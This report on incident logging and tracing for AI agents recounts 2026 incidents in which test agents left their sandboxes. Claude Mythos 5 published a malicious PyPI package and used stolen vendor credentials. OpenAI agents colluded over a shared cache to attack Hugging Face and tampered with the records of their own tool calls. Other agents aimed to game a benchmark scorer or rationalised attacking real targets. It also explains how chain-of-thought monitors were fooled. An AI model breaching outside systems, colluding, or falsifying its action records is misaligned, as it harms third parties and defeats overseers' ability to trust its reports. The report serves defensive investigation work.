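# What AI developers should log when their agents act on other organisations' systems

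## How agents affect systems outside their sandbox

An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task by issuing commands to software tools and reading the results. Agents run code, browse the web, send email and fill in forms, often on computers that don't belong to the company that built the model. An outside effect is any change, access or disclosure that an agent causes on those computers, and the affected party is the person or organisation whose system or data it touches. Most outside effects are routine and requested, such as a meeting reminder sent to a client. During 2026, however, several AI developers discovered that their agents had entered other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The developers then had to use whatever records they had to establish what the agents had done.

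A model by itself only produces text. To act, it writes tool calls, each of which is a single request to do something, such as run a shell command or fetch a web page. The program around the model, called the harness, gives it the task, finds the tool calls in its output, carries them out and returns the results. The model usually writes out its reasoning (its chain of thought), makes a call, reads the result and reasons again. This cycle can repeat for hundreds or thousands of steps. A run is one agent's work on one task from start to finish.

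Developers normally run an agent inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The transcript of the run is the sequence of prompts, reasoning, tool calls and results. It is the natural place to start an investigation, but it covers only the model's inputs and outputs, and outside effects happen on someone else's machine. For example, one tool call can start a script that contacts forty servers, but the transcript will contain only the command and whatever the script printed. Two other records help to supply the missing information. The harness can write an action log, a structured, timestamped record of each tool call and its result. Equipment outside the agent's control can keep an egress record of the network traffic leaving the sandbox.

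### What the developer can see

How much a developer can record depends mostly on who operates the harness.

In training and testing, the developer runs the agent and its model, and usually the sandbox and its network connection, so in principle it can record everything up to the edge of its own equipment. Outside contractors complicate this. Irregular, a company that builds cybersecurity tests for AI developers, supplied the environments in which Anthropic's models reached real systems. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that a misunderstanding between the two companies had left those environments connected to the internet without either company knowing. It added that both could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, so at least part of the problem was that nobody had read the records closely enough.

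Developers also operate agents as products for customers, such as Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) explains that the company can link requests across sessions and follow a piece of work from beginning to end because Claude Code is its own product. OpenAI's Operator browsed the web in a browser that OpenAI supplied, so OpenAI could also access the browser's state. Developers' records can still have gaps. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of a log of browser snapshots, which may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session. Some customers also have agreements under which the developer stores no data by default.

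Developers see much less when customers build their own agents and call the model through its programming interface (API). The customer then writes the harness, and the developer receives a stream of separate requests, which Anthropic has no reliable way to group into sessions. For its study, Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls from its public API one at a time and could not tell whether the financial trades among them went through. It suspected that many of the apparent data thefts were tests. A person may also have reviewed an action downstream without Anthropic seeing it. An investigation of an API agent therefore needs both the developer's record of what the model requested and the evidence that the action ran, which only the customer holds.

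Only 0.8% of the actions in that sample appeared irreversible, and the typical case was an email to a customer. Claude made that classification, and Anthropic checked it against internal data where it could. Across a large provider's traffic, even 0.8% amounts to a lot of irreversible actions.

People can also download models and run them on hardware they choose, in which case the developer may have no record of the deployment. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) discusses whether the companies that rent out computing power could oversee the largest of these deployments.

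The incidents that prompted most of the current interest in agent logs happened in tests, where visibility ought to be best. According to Anthropic's announcement of its own review, OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported an incident in its testing of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic left that incident for a separate assessment. Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had entered protected systems of three real companies during an exercise run by Irregular, according to the breach tracker Rankiteo. Meta also confirmed a case, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026).

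### The Claude Mythos 5 package incident

The best documented of these cases is one of Anthropic's. The company described it briefly on 30 July 2026 and at length in an alignment assessment in September. For the assessment, it numbered the model's actions from 0 to 1,881 and released the transcript.

Anthropic set Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model must break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve hidden text called the flag. The prompt stated that there was no internet access but did not list which systems were in scope. By action 30, the model had found credentials inside the exercise that gave it a route to the real internet. An egress record would show this step as the first connection to a public address. That connection alone should have raised an alarm, because there should have been none.

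Between actions 60 and 69, the model settled on a plan to publish a package on PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. A document in the exercise indicated that an employee of the fictional company would periodically install a certain Python package, and no package of that name existed on PyPI. If the model published one, the target would install it and run its code. Only the transcript can show this plan, because the model had not yet affected anyone else's system.

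The model needed an account to publish on PyPI, and an email address to register the account. It tried many email providers (roughly actions 85 to 300), then looked for a phone number with which to register an address, and tried to find money to pay for the number, including by using credentials for online payment processors. These attempts failed. Eventually it found a free, disposable email service whose domain PyPI had not blocked, and registered. The action log covers this period, with one entry for each attempted sign-up or payment, including the failures. An abandoned registration may still have left an account behind, and the provider has no reason to connect it with an AI developer. PyPI's *Prohibiting inbox.ru email domain registrations* (2025) describes a spam campaign of more than 250 accounts and 1,500 projects, which PyPI's administrators tied to a single email domain. If a developer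 can supply the address its agent used, PyPI can search its own records for it.

The agent published the package between actions 1,395 and 1,450. The July account mentions a package without giving versions, while the September assessment specifies three. An action log should have an entry for each upload, with the package name, the version, the time and a fingerprint of the file, so that investigators can settle such details immediately. Each version must be removed separately, and different systems may have installed different ones.

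The package stayed online for about an hour before PyPI's automated security systems removed it. The developer's own records are not enough to establish that interval, because the harness can log the time of the upload, but the agent's log would show the removal only if the agent checked the package again. Registries do keep such times. After an unrelated attack on LiteLLM, a popular Python package, PyPI (2026) said that the first report came 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload and the quarantine 2 hours 32 minutes after it.

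Fifteen systems outside the exercise installed the package. In July Anthropic identified one of them as a security company's malware scanner. By September it believed that all fifteen belonged to security vendors, which install new packages in their own sandboxes to check them. If so, the episode is less alarming than if ordinary users had been affected, but this was luck, since anyone could have installed the package. The registry's download data and the connections that the installed code made back to the collection point the model had set up are both evidence of how many systems installed it.

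One vendor's scanner leaked its access credentials to that collection point. Between actions 1,456 and 1,560, the model harvested credentials and used the vendor's to enter a live database. An action log kept by the developer would show which credential the model used, which address it accessed, and what the system returned. The vendor's access log would show a login that looked valid. The run ended when the session timed out, while the model was preparing another malicious package.

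For most of this time, the agent called the environment a simulation in its chain of thought. Anthropic later showed the individual tool results, without context, to separate instances of the same model, which judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. In the original run, the agent's reasoning clearly labelled evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of all actions. At action 81 the agent remarked that PyPI's protection against automated sign-ups "smells like the REAL internet", but one action later it had explained this away. An investigator who relied on the reasoning text to identify the systems the agent had touched would conclude that no one was affected.

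In July, Anthropic wrote that the model had believed the registry was part of the simulation. In September, it said it had made that claim too confidently and had relied too much on the model's own statements. Anthropic also tested new monitors that review the chain of thought after the fact. They missed this incident because they relied on the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. It seems fairly clear that logs need to show what an agent did without relying on its explanation of why. The chain of thought is still worth keeping, since no other record would explain why the model chose that particular package name.

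### What an investigation has to answer

Tracing the case backwards raises seven questions. The answers below are for the Mythos 5 package and are limited to what is in Anthropic's two accounts.

| Question | Answer in the Mythos 5 case | Where the evidence sits |
|---|---|---|
| Which run? | A single run, among 141,006 that Anthropic first reviewed | Run identifier on every log entry |
| Which action? | Uploads at 1,395–1,450; credential harvesting and use at 1,456–1,560 | Action log, transcript |
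| When? | Online for about an hour | Action log for the upload, PyPI for the removal |
| Against whom? | PyPI, fifteen systems that installed the package, one vendor's database, assorted email and payment services | Egress record, action log, the affected parties' logs |
| With whose credentials? | Some found in the exercise, an account the model made itself, and a security vendor's | Action log |
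| What data moved? | The vendor's credentials, plus whatever the model read in the database | Tool results, egress record, the vendor's log |
| What remains? | PyPI removed the package; accounts and copied credentials need separate checks | Follow-up with each affected party |

Several runs can affect the same organisation. In one of Anthropic's incidents, four runs of the same test, using Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of the fictional target. During the attack, the model found user accounts such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI instances had left. A developer that stopped looking after finding one of those runs would have given the company an incomplete list of what had happened to it.

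The date of an incident can also go unrecorded. The AI Incident Database's *Claude Mythos 5*, a page in a public catalogue of AI failures, lists the package case under 30 July 2026, the day Anthropic disclosed it. The company had already found the run by 24 July, so the upload was earlier still. A security vendor checking last summer's logs for the package needs the hour of the upload, which the disclosure date doesn't provide.

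Identifying whom an agent acted against also matters to organisations that were not involved. Anthropic did not name the security company whose scanner leaked its credentials. A day after the disclosure, *Anthropic Incident* (Sharma, 2026) announced that StepSecurity, a software security firm, was not that company and that Anthropic had confirmed this in writing. Anthropic could give that assurance only if its records identified the affected company clearly enough to rule out others.

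Developers are probably most tempted to skip the question of what remains after a run, since the run is over and the sandbox is gone. In Anthropic's other incidents, an agent deleted a user account, another placed a remote-control script on a stranger's machine, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 changed a system's settings to make it easier to enter. These changes persist after the run ends, and developers can't count on the systems' owners to find them. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the three organisations in the July disclosure, and neither had noticed anything, so the developer's record was their only warning.

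### Earlier frameworks for agent records

Researchers had asked for records of this kind before the incidents. In 2024 Chan and colleagues used the word "visibility" for information about who uses AI agents, and where, why and how they use them, and assessed three ways to increase it. An agent identifier marks an agent's output, for example with a header on a web request, so the recipient can tell that an agent sent it and perhaps which one. Real-time monitoring analyses activity as it happens and need not store anything. Activity logs keep inputs and outputs for later investigation.

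They also note that the deployer, meaning whoever operates the agent and serves it to users, generally has access to all its outputs, while the provider of an outside service sees only the requests that reach that service. They suggest that both could keep logs, since the deployer's may be more useful for understanding how a tool affects the agent's overall behaviour, and the provider's for understanding the tool's own impacts. The package incident fits this account. PyPI could see an upload but not the reason for it, while Anthropic had the reason but relied on others for information about much of the aftermath.

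Identifiers fit less well. An identifier on the run's traffic might have let PyPI contact Anthropic within the hour, but someone has to attach it, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew there was any outgoing traffic. Chan and colleagues also concentrated on agents already in use, because the scope and severity of their effects may not be apparent during development. That was reasonable in 2024, but the 2026 incidents came from tests. Several of those tests were on unreleased models, and a logging policy that begins at release would have missed those.

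The 2025 framework by Ezell and colleagues is closer to a working checklist. It borrows from accident investigation in fields such as aviation, and sorts the causes of an incident into system factors (training data, system prompts, the code around the model), contextual factors (the task, the tools, the information the agent meets) and cognitive errors. Cognitive errors are observable failures in how an agent takes in information, interprets it, decides and acts. Ezell and colleagues do not assume that an agent's mind works like a person's. In the Mythos 5 run, the open internet connection and the missing scope limits would be contextual factors, and the misreading of evidence would be a cognitive error. The training that made such misreading likely would count as a system factor, though Anthropic looked for a single root cause in the training and did not find one.

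To test explanations like these, an investigator needs three bodies of information:

- activity logs for every component of the agent, with timestamps and identifiers
- system documentation, including the exact model version and a log of changes
- information about each tool, including what the agent did or tried to do with it, what came back, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after

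The list for tools includes how the agent gained access. Ezell and colleagues' examples are a tool with no access requirements, credentials from the user, credentials from the developer, and an account that the agent created for itself. Mythos 5 created its own account, then entered the database with credentials taken from an affected party. The examples don't include using credentials taken in this way, which is arguably the access route that most needs a log entry.

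Ezell and colleagues designed their framework to find the causes of incidents, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) still describes incident analysis in AI safety as nascent. A developer in Anthropic's position in July 2026 more urgently needed to tell three organisations what had happened to them. Most of the seven questions correspond to items the framework would keep: identifiers for the run, tool calls for the action, timestamps for the time, access details for the credentials, and tool results for the data. The framework has no separate item for the affected party. The closest item to "What remains?" is the tool's state after the interaction. A developer can easily record that state for a shopping cart in its own browser, but it has to ask the owner about the state of another organisation's database.

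## The action log: what to record at each step

Security engineers worked out what a log entry should contain well before AI agents existed. The usual reference is *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its control AU-3 requires audit records to establish six things about an event, all of which apply to agents with a little interpretation.

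| AU-3 item | Field in an agent's action log | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Type of event | Kind of action | Package upload |
| When it occurred | Start and end times, in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) | 09:21:07 to 09:21:10 |
| Where it occurred | Sandbox that ran the command, and the destination | Sandbox 0192, to PyPI |
| Source | Run that made the tool call | Run 7f3a |
| Outcome | Success or failure, and the result that came back | Upload accepted |
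| Identities involved | Account and credential used, files and organisations affected | Account the agent had registered |

On an ordinary office system, a log entry usually identifies the person who logged in. An agent can use several identities in one run, as Claude Mythos 5 did, so the harness has to record which account and credential the agent used for every action.

NIST lets each organisation decide which events to log, but requires it to explain why its choice would support a later investigation. Its examples of events include failed logins and the use of external credentials. For agents, the easiest choice to defend is to log every tool call, including failed ones, because a developer can't tell in advance which calls will affect somebody else.

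NIST also plans versions of its controls for single agents and for groups of agents. The project is now called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, because a September 2026 executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage. As of 20 October 2026, the only overlay outline available was for predictive AI, so developers of agents have to adapt the controls themselves.

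### Fields that agents need beyond AU-3

AU-3 allows extra fields, but NIST suggests limiting them to what an audit needs, because surplus information can mislead investigators or make it harder to find what they are looking for. The 2026 incidents give a fair idea of which extra fields are worth recording.

Every entry needs a run identifier assigned by the harness, because an investigation becomes confusing when the agents' own names are the main guide. In July 2026, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym used a shared software cache as a message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation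 of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The researchers first thought "PHASEONE", which recurred in the messages, was a project stage, but it was the name of an agent, and a second agent had adopted a version of it.

If one agent starts another through the harness, the new run also needs a parent-run identifier. This won't capture every chain of command. One agent on the message board gave out hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work that traced back to it. OpenAI had launched these agents to work separately, so a parent-run identifier would not have linked them, and the investigators had to work out the links from the messages.

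A sequence number goes up by one with each action. It keeps entries in order when their timestamps are too coarse, and it shows when entries are missing. For example, if entry 1,405 comes directly after 1,402, two are missing. The harness should keep the counter outside the sandbox so that restarting the sandbox doesn't reset it.

Developers should log the exact checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training), because the product name is too vague to identify the model. The agent in Anthropic's January 2026 incident, for example, was an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 and may have behaved differently from the released version. Developers should also keep the checkpoint so that it can be run again. Anthropic could rerun Mythos 5 from chosen points in its transcript, but Wijk and colleagues could not query the model behind about 95% of the agents they studied, because OpenAI had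 deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

The log also needs the exact system prompt (the standing instructions that the harness gives the model), any later instructions and when each was given, and the versions of the harness and tools. The timing of an instruction matters as well as its wording. When Anthropic added a reminder about scope to replays of the Mythos 5 run, the model stopped at once in 90% of them if the reminder was the last thing in its context, and in 40% if the reminder was three turns old.

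During long runs, the harness replaces earlier parts of the transcript with a summary to save space, which is called compaction. The Mythos 5 run had two compactions. Anthropic paused copies of the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The model almost never acknowledged that they might shortly before the second compaction, but did so about 40% of the time just afterwards. The harness should log each summary in full, because the model relies on it from then on.

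Arguments are the exact text of a command or request, together with any file it depends on. An internal research model at Anthropic scanned roughly 9,000 internet targets in one of the July incidents. If a scan command gives only the name of a file listing its targets, the log is of little use without a copy of that file.

Deciding how much of each result to keep is harder. A developer can store the full text or only its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the data. A hash takes up almost no space and lets the developer prove later that a copy is unchanged, but nobody can recover the data from it. Anthropic needed the full text of the Mythos 5 tool results to show them to fresh instances of the model. But in the Opus 4.7 incident, the agent downloaded user data in bulk from a real company, and a full log would hold a second copy of that data. Developers could reasonably keep full results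 by default but, for data belonging to someone else, keep only a hash and enough description to tell the owner which records the agent took.

Developers often switch safeguards off for cybersecurity tests, so the log should record which ones were running. Anthropic's models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ran without cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking activity. Anthropic later found that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents. Without this record, an investigator can't tell whether a filter missed an action or wasn't running.

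The approval field should name the person or rule that allowed the action, or state that nobody approved it. NIST already includes approvals among the actions that an organisation may need to prove. For agents, the NIST draft *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) lists the link back to a human's authorization as an open question. The harness should fill in this field from the approval itself, never from the agent's account of it. During the OpenAI incident, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository. One of the AI agents that helped Wijk and colleagues with their analysis judged this less concerning because the agent had approval from the message board, but that approval came from other agents taking part in the incident.

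### Requested, executed and confirmed actions

An action on another organisation's system has three stages, which a log can easily record as one. The model requests the action by writing a tool call, the harness executes the call, and the remote system confirms that the change took place. Below is a complete record of one package upload, with fictitious values and a separate entry for each stage. Twine is a common program for uploading Python packages, and an exit status of 0 means a program finished without reporting an error.

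```
ENTRY 1: REQUESTED
run / action       7f3a / 1402
parent run         none
time               2026-05-14 09:21:07.412 UTC
event type         package upload
model checkpoint   model-x, training step 48000
system prompt      version 12, hash 91c4e0
harness / tool     harness 5.3 / shell 3.1
sandbox            0192
arguments          twine upload examplepkg-0.0.2.tar.gz
file               hash 5d20b7, copy in log store
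account            PyPI account registered at action 1388
credential         upload token, fingerprint a83f11
safeguards         cyber classifier off
internet access    off, according to configuration
approved by        nobody
reasoning          separate store, 7f3a / 1402

ENTRY 2: EXECUTED
run / action       7f3a / 1402
started            2026-05-14 09:21:07.690 UTC
ended              2026-05-14 09:21:10.118 UTC
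destination        PyPI, according to tool output
exit status        0
result             full text in log store, hash c7709e

ENTRY 3: CONFIRMED
run / action       7f3a / 1402
time               2026-05-14 09:21:41.030 UTC
affected party     PyPI
method             harness checked the public package index
answer             version 0.0.2 present, file hash matches
time from PyPI     2026-05-14 09:21:09 UTC
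remaining effect   package online at time of check
```

A simple automated check could raise an alarm from this record alone, because the configuration has internet access switched off but the tool's output indicates that the upload reached PyPI.

The harness should write the first log entry for each action before running it. In the OpenAI incident, several agents apparently crashed their own machines or lost the ability to run tool calls while experimenting. If a harness logs an action only after the result comes back, the action that caused the crash is the one most likely to be missing.

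A request also doesn't show what ran. A safeguard or a person may block it, in which case the log should record the refusal. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents had tampered with some tool calls so that the recorded command was not the one that ran. The execution entry therefore has to come from the component that ran the command, and the agent must not be able to alter that component.

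Successful execution, in turn, doesn't establish that anything changed on the other system. One of the datasets that Wijk and colleagues built from the agents' transcripts contained about 110,000 seemingly distinct messages, far more than the board appears to have held. They attribute much of the excess to messages that agents tried and failed to post, for example because the text was too long. Agents also tried to open Hugging Face accounts, but OpenAI had not observed a successful attempt. A developer that counted each request as a new account would be asking Hugging Face to look for accounts that probably never existed.

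Recording an action as failed when it took effect is more dangerous than the reverse. A remote system may carry out a request but lose the connection before it can reply, and the agent's tool will then report an error. Effects can also arrive late. One agent had started a background process that posted to the message board whenever a particular program ran, and one of these posts appeared about three and a half hours after the agent's transcript ended. The harness therefore needs to be able to add a confirmation to an old action, and the log should list the action as "unconfirmed" until somebody has checked.

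Checking is sometimes harder than it is for a public package. If an agent has broken into a company's database, the developer can't log in again to see what changed, because that would be a second intrusion. The developer has to ask the owner, then record the answer and who gave it.

### Missing times and missing actions in the OpenAI transcripts

The roughly 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues were very long and included the agents' raw reasoning. They had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct the action times within the time and computing power available.

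The investigators therefore estimated the times. They looked for steps where an agent had seen the time, perhaps because it ran a command that printed the date or received a web response that included one. They then spread the actions evenly between these points. If an agent saw the time at 10:00 and again at 10:10, with twenty steps in between, the tenth step would get a time of about 10:05.

To test the method, Wijk and colleagues hid known times one by one, about 139,000 in all, and estimated each from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours off. This is impressive for a method put together in a few days, but known times tend to cluster, so the test is weak evidence of accuracy over long stretches without any. One apparent case of tampering seemed to predate the message board, and the investigators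 couldn't tell whether the transcript was out of order, the time was wrong or no tampering had occurred.

Estimates like these are good enough to show the general course of an attack, but much less useful to an affected party trying to find one request in a busy server's log. OpenAI retrieved exact times for 20 actions when the investigators asked, so at least some exact times existed, but nobody had attached them to the transcripts.

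Some actions were missing from the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues took 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. They found it for 93. For six more, they could identify the agent but not the action. Three messages were posted after the agent's transcript ended, and two fell in a period that a container reset had erased. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, but that the transcripts captured only a bit over 90% of it.

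A container reset returns an agent's working environment to an earlier state. In this case it also wiped the recent part of the transcript and the agent's memory of it, but the agent's messages stayed on the board. One agent reasoned about finding messages it had written but did not remember sending. A package on PyPI would also survive a reset, so the harness must keep the action log where a reset can't erase it and log the reset as an event.

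An unknown share of the transcripts also appeared to stop early. Around 01:30 on 12 July, many agents stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues thought some outside process had probably killed them, but did not know what it was. If each log closed with an entry giving the time and the reason the agent stopped (task finished, budget spent, operator intervention, crash), a reader could tell whether the agent had stopped or only the logging had. NIST separately requires an alert when logging fails.

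The investigators could estimate the share of missing records only because the message board survived, giving them an independent list of what the agents had posted. For most outside effects, the developer has no such list, so unbroken sequence numbers are probably the best available check.

### Chain of thought as evidence

Reasoning text can reveal a motive that the actions alone would not. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, their reasoning and messages suggested that they mostly wanted to learn how their benchmark's scoring worked, so that they could trick it. An investigator with only the action log might have assumed that they wanted to steal the answers. In Anthropic's Opus 4.7 incident, the reasoning showed that the model had recognised its target as a real company, and in two of the four runs it rationalised that the company must be part of the exercise. Clearer limits on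 scope might have prevented that attack, but a more convincing simulation would not have.

Investigators go wrong when they take the text as a report of what the model believed, as Anthropic's July account repeatedly did. It described Claude as acting on a false belief that everything it could reach was in scope, and on that basis judged the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment, meaning failures in the model's own goals or conduct. The September assessment withdrew the strong claims about belief and found two forms of misalignment, biased reasoning and recklessness. This changed the remedy too, because isolating the test network properly would not make the model less reckless.

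Anthropic changed its mind partly because of replays in which it edited the evidence shown to the model. At action 67, just before Mythos 5 committed to uploading the package, stronger signs of a real internet raised the share of replays in which the model noted that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%, but should have fallen if the model had been acting that way because it believed everything was simulated.

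The stated belief still had some effect, however. When Anthropic added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading, but the model's statements depended somewhat on the audience. The model acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when told that the answer was private, compared with 13% otherwise.

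AI reviewers can be misled in the same way as human ones. The monitors accepted Mythos 5's account of a simulation, and the AI agents that Wijk and colleagues used for their analysis often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript they were reading.

There are reasonable arguments for not keeping reasoning text at all. It is bulky, may contain personal data, and doesn't include everything that influences the model. It can also mislead, which is one of NIST's reasons for limiting extra fields. Developers also treat it as commercially sensitive. OpenAI, for example, let Wijk and colleagues publish only thirty verbatim excerpts. But commercial sensitivity is a reason to control who sees the text, and has little bearing on whether to store it.

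The case for keeping the reasoning seems stronger. Anthropic needed the original reasoning to discover that its July account was wrong, because it found the error by comparing that reasoning with the model's judgements of the same evidence out of context. It still trusts reasoning text and answers to follow-up questions more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That is a modest endorsement, but the alternatives also have problems. In the OpenAI incident, at least 20% of the agents showed interest in tampering with the record of their actions, while a search of the transcripts found no sign of agents planning to manipulate their reasoning to fool the scorer. The reasoning may therefore have been the more reliable record in that incident, though this could change if models learn that investigators rely on it.

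Booth and colleagues ask how agents can log "their actions and intent" in a verifiable way. A developer can verify only what the model wrote before it acted, which doesn't establish that this was its reason for acting. The harness should therefore store reasoning separately, link it to the action by run and sequence number, and never use it to fill in the destination, the affected party or the outcome. The developer could then tell PyPI that the model had described the registry as simulated, without claiming to know whether the model believed it.

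## Trace formats and agent-tracing tools

An action log works well when one harness runs one agent. Larger systems divide the work among several programs, each with its own log, so an investigator has to work out which entries belong to the same job. Software engineers had the same problem with websites, where one click can start requests to dozens of internal services. They solved it by giving each job an identifier that every program copies into its records. A trace is the linked record of one job across several programs, and a span is one timed step in it. Each span has its own identifier and also stores the identifier of its parent, the span that started it, so software can arrange the spans as a tree.

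*Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a multi-agent system that has traces but doesn't pass the trace identifier from one agent to the next. Each agent writes its own log, so following a request means joining the logs of all the agents it reached.

### How a trace identifier passes between programs

W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a web standard, defines a header called `traceparent` that a program adds to its web requests. One of the standard's examples is:

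```
traceparent: 00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01
```

| Field | Value in the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Version | `00` | Version of the header format |
| Trace ID | `0af7…319c` (32 characters) | The whole trace |
| Parent ID | `b7ad…3331` (16 characters) | The caller's span |
| Flags | `01` | The caller may have recorded this request |

A program that receives the header keeps the trace ID, creates its own span and records the caller's span as the parent. When it sends a request to another program, it puts its span ID in the header's parent field. If it doesn't receive a valid header, it starts a new trace.

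A program may also restart the trace deliberately when it contacts another organisation, because the recipient could use the identifier to link separate requests. W3C considers this risk more theoretical than practical and wants restarts kept to a minimum. Restarting the trace there makes an investigation harder, because the trace ID may be the only value that both organisations could have logged. Even a matching ID doesn't prove that two records are connected, because whoever writes a request can forge the identifier in its header, a risk W3C warns about.

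### The OpenTelemetry conventions for generative AI

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that provides tracing software and standard names for the contents of spans. Three kinds of span in its generative AI conventions are most relevant to agents.

| Step | Span name | Main attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Model call | `chat` and the model's name | Provider, model requested, model that answered, response ID, token counts, reason the model stopped |
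| Agent invocation | `invoke_agent` and the agent's name | Agent's ID, name and version, conversation ID |
| Tool execution | `execute_tool` and the tool's name | Tool name |

In OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, every attribute specific to generative AI has the status "Development", so its name or meaning can still change. Only a few general attributes are stable, including the error type and the server address. On a model call, the server address is that of the model's server, so it doesn't identify an affected party. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* gives agent invocations the same "Development" status. Neither document has an attribute for the credential an agent used or the person who approved an action, so developers have to add those.

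OpenTelemetry makes recording prompts, outputs and system instructions opt-in, and warns that they may contain sensitive information. Tool-call arguments and results are part of the chat history, which is also opt-in. With the default settings, a trace could therefore show that an agent ran a shell tool for three seconds but not which command it ran. The simplest remedy is probably to keep the content in the action log and add the trace and span IDs to each entry.

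The conventions are also unsettled. The project moved them to their own repository in June 2026 and replaced the old page with a notice, OpenTelemetry's *Moved*. Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026) reports that the new repository had no official release as of 21 August. Some names have already changed. In version 1.37, `gen_ai.provider.name` replaced `gen_ai.system`, according to the database company Greptime (2026). OpenTelemetry said that existing software on version 1.36 or earlier should keep using the old names by default. An investigator who searches only for the new name will miss spans from that software and get no error message, so developers should record the version of the conventions with each trace.

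### Where a trace ends

Suppose a coordinating agent asks a subagent, which runs as a separate program, to publish a package on an outside registry. In the resulting trace below, the trace ID and the last span's ID come from W3C's example, and the other identifiers are made up and shortened.

```
TRACE 0af7...319c

invoke_agent coordinator           span 11c2   parent none
  chat model-x                     span 27d0   parent 11c2
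  invoke_agent publisher           span 3e94   parent 11c2
    --- traceparent passes to the subagent's program ---
    chat model-x                   span 58af   parent 3e94
    execute_tool shell             span 6b13   parent 3e94
      POST (package upload)        span b7ad   parent 6b13

====== TRACE ENDS: the request leaves for the registry ======

        registry accepts the upload         no span
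        registry publishes the package      no span
        another company installs it         no span
```

The upload request can carry the `traceparent` header, but the registry doesn't have to keep it. There is also no settled way for the registry to return its own identifier. W3C's editors drafted a response header for this purpose but removed it in October 2025, according to http.dev's reference page *Traceresponse*. The editors moved the same information into a header meant for server timings. Very few systems had adopted the original header.

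Some outside services keep the caller's identifier. Gcore runs a content-delivery network, which relays traffic for other companies' websites. Its *traceparent header for troubleshooting* describes network logs that can include the header exactly as the client sent it. An investigator could ask a service like this to search its logs for the trace ID. With most services, the developer will probably have to match records by time, address and account.

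The trace may also end one step earlier. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) points out that adding tracing to an agent doesn't add it to the scripts and programs the agent starts. If the upload program has no tracing of its own, the last span is the shell command, and no `traceparent` header leaves the sandbox. This will often happen with agents that do most of their work through a shell.

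### Sampling, truncation and dropped spans

Companies mostly use traces to monitor performance. An engineer can learn a lot about why a website is slow from a small share of its requests, but an investigator needs the particular runs that acted on another organisation's system.

Sampling means keeping only some traces, and W3C gives one in 100 as an example. Suppose a developer keeps each trace with a 10% probability, independently of the others, and an incident involves seven runs with one trace each. The developer has about a 48% chance of keeping none of the seven traces (0.9⁷), about a 37% chance of keeping exactly one, and a one in ten million chance of keeping them all (0.1⁷). The developer will therefore usually have either no evidence or a single run that looks like an isolated event. The chance of keeping all seven would still be only 48% if the developer kept 90% of traces, and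 would be 93% if it kept 99%. For an incident with one run, such as the Mythos 5 package, 10% sampling would leave a 90% chance of having no trace.

Some tracing systems wait for the result and then keep the traces that were slow or had errors. This is sensible for debugging, but it can discard the trace of an agent's successful upload to a stranger's registry, because that upload looks like a healthy request. Sampling can also leave traces with pieces missing if each program decides separately what to keep. The flag in `traceparent` indicates whether the caller may have recorded the request, but W3C treats it as a recommendation, so the next program can ignore it.

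Data can also be lost less obviously, because OpenTelemetry allows tracing software to truncate prompts and outputs. If an agent passes 9,000 internet addresses to a scanning program and the software keeps the first 1,000 characters, about 70 addresses survive. Where a limit is unavoidable, the software should at least record that something is missing. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a tracing tool that captures at most about 128 KiB of each encrypted record and flags incomplete ones.

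Spans can also be lost under load. Tracing software commonly holds finished spans in a queue in memory, sends them in batches, and discards some when the queue is full to avoid slowing the application. An agent that suddenly contacts thousands of servers could fill the queue, and spans would then be lost when the record matters most. The software also normally sends a span only after the step it records has ended, so a tool call that crashes the machine may leave no span.

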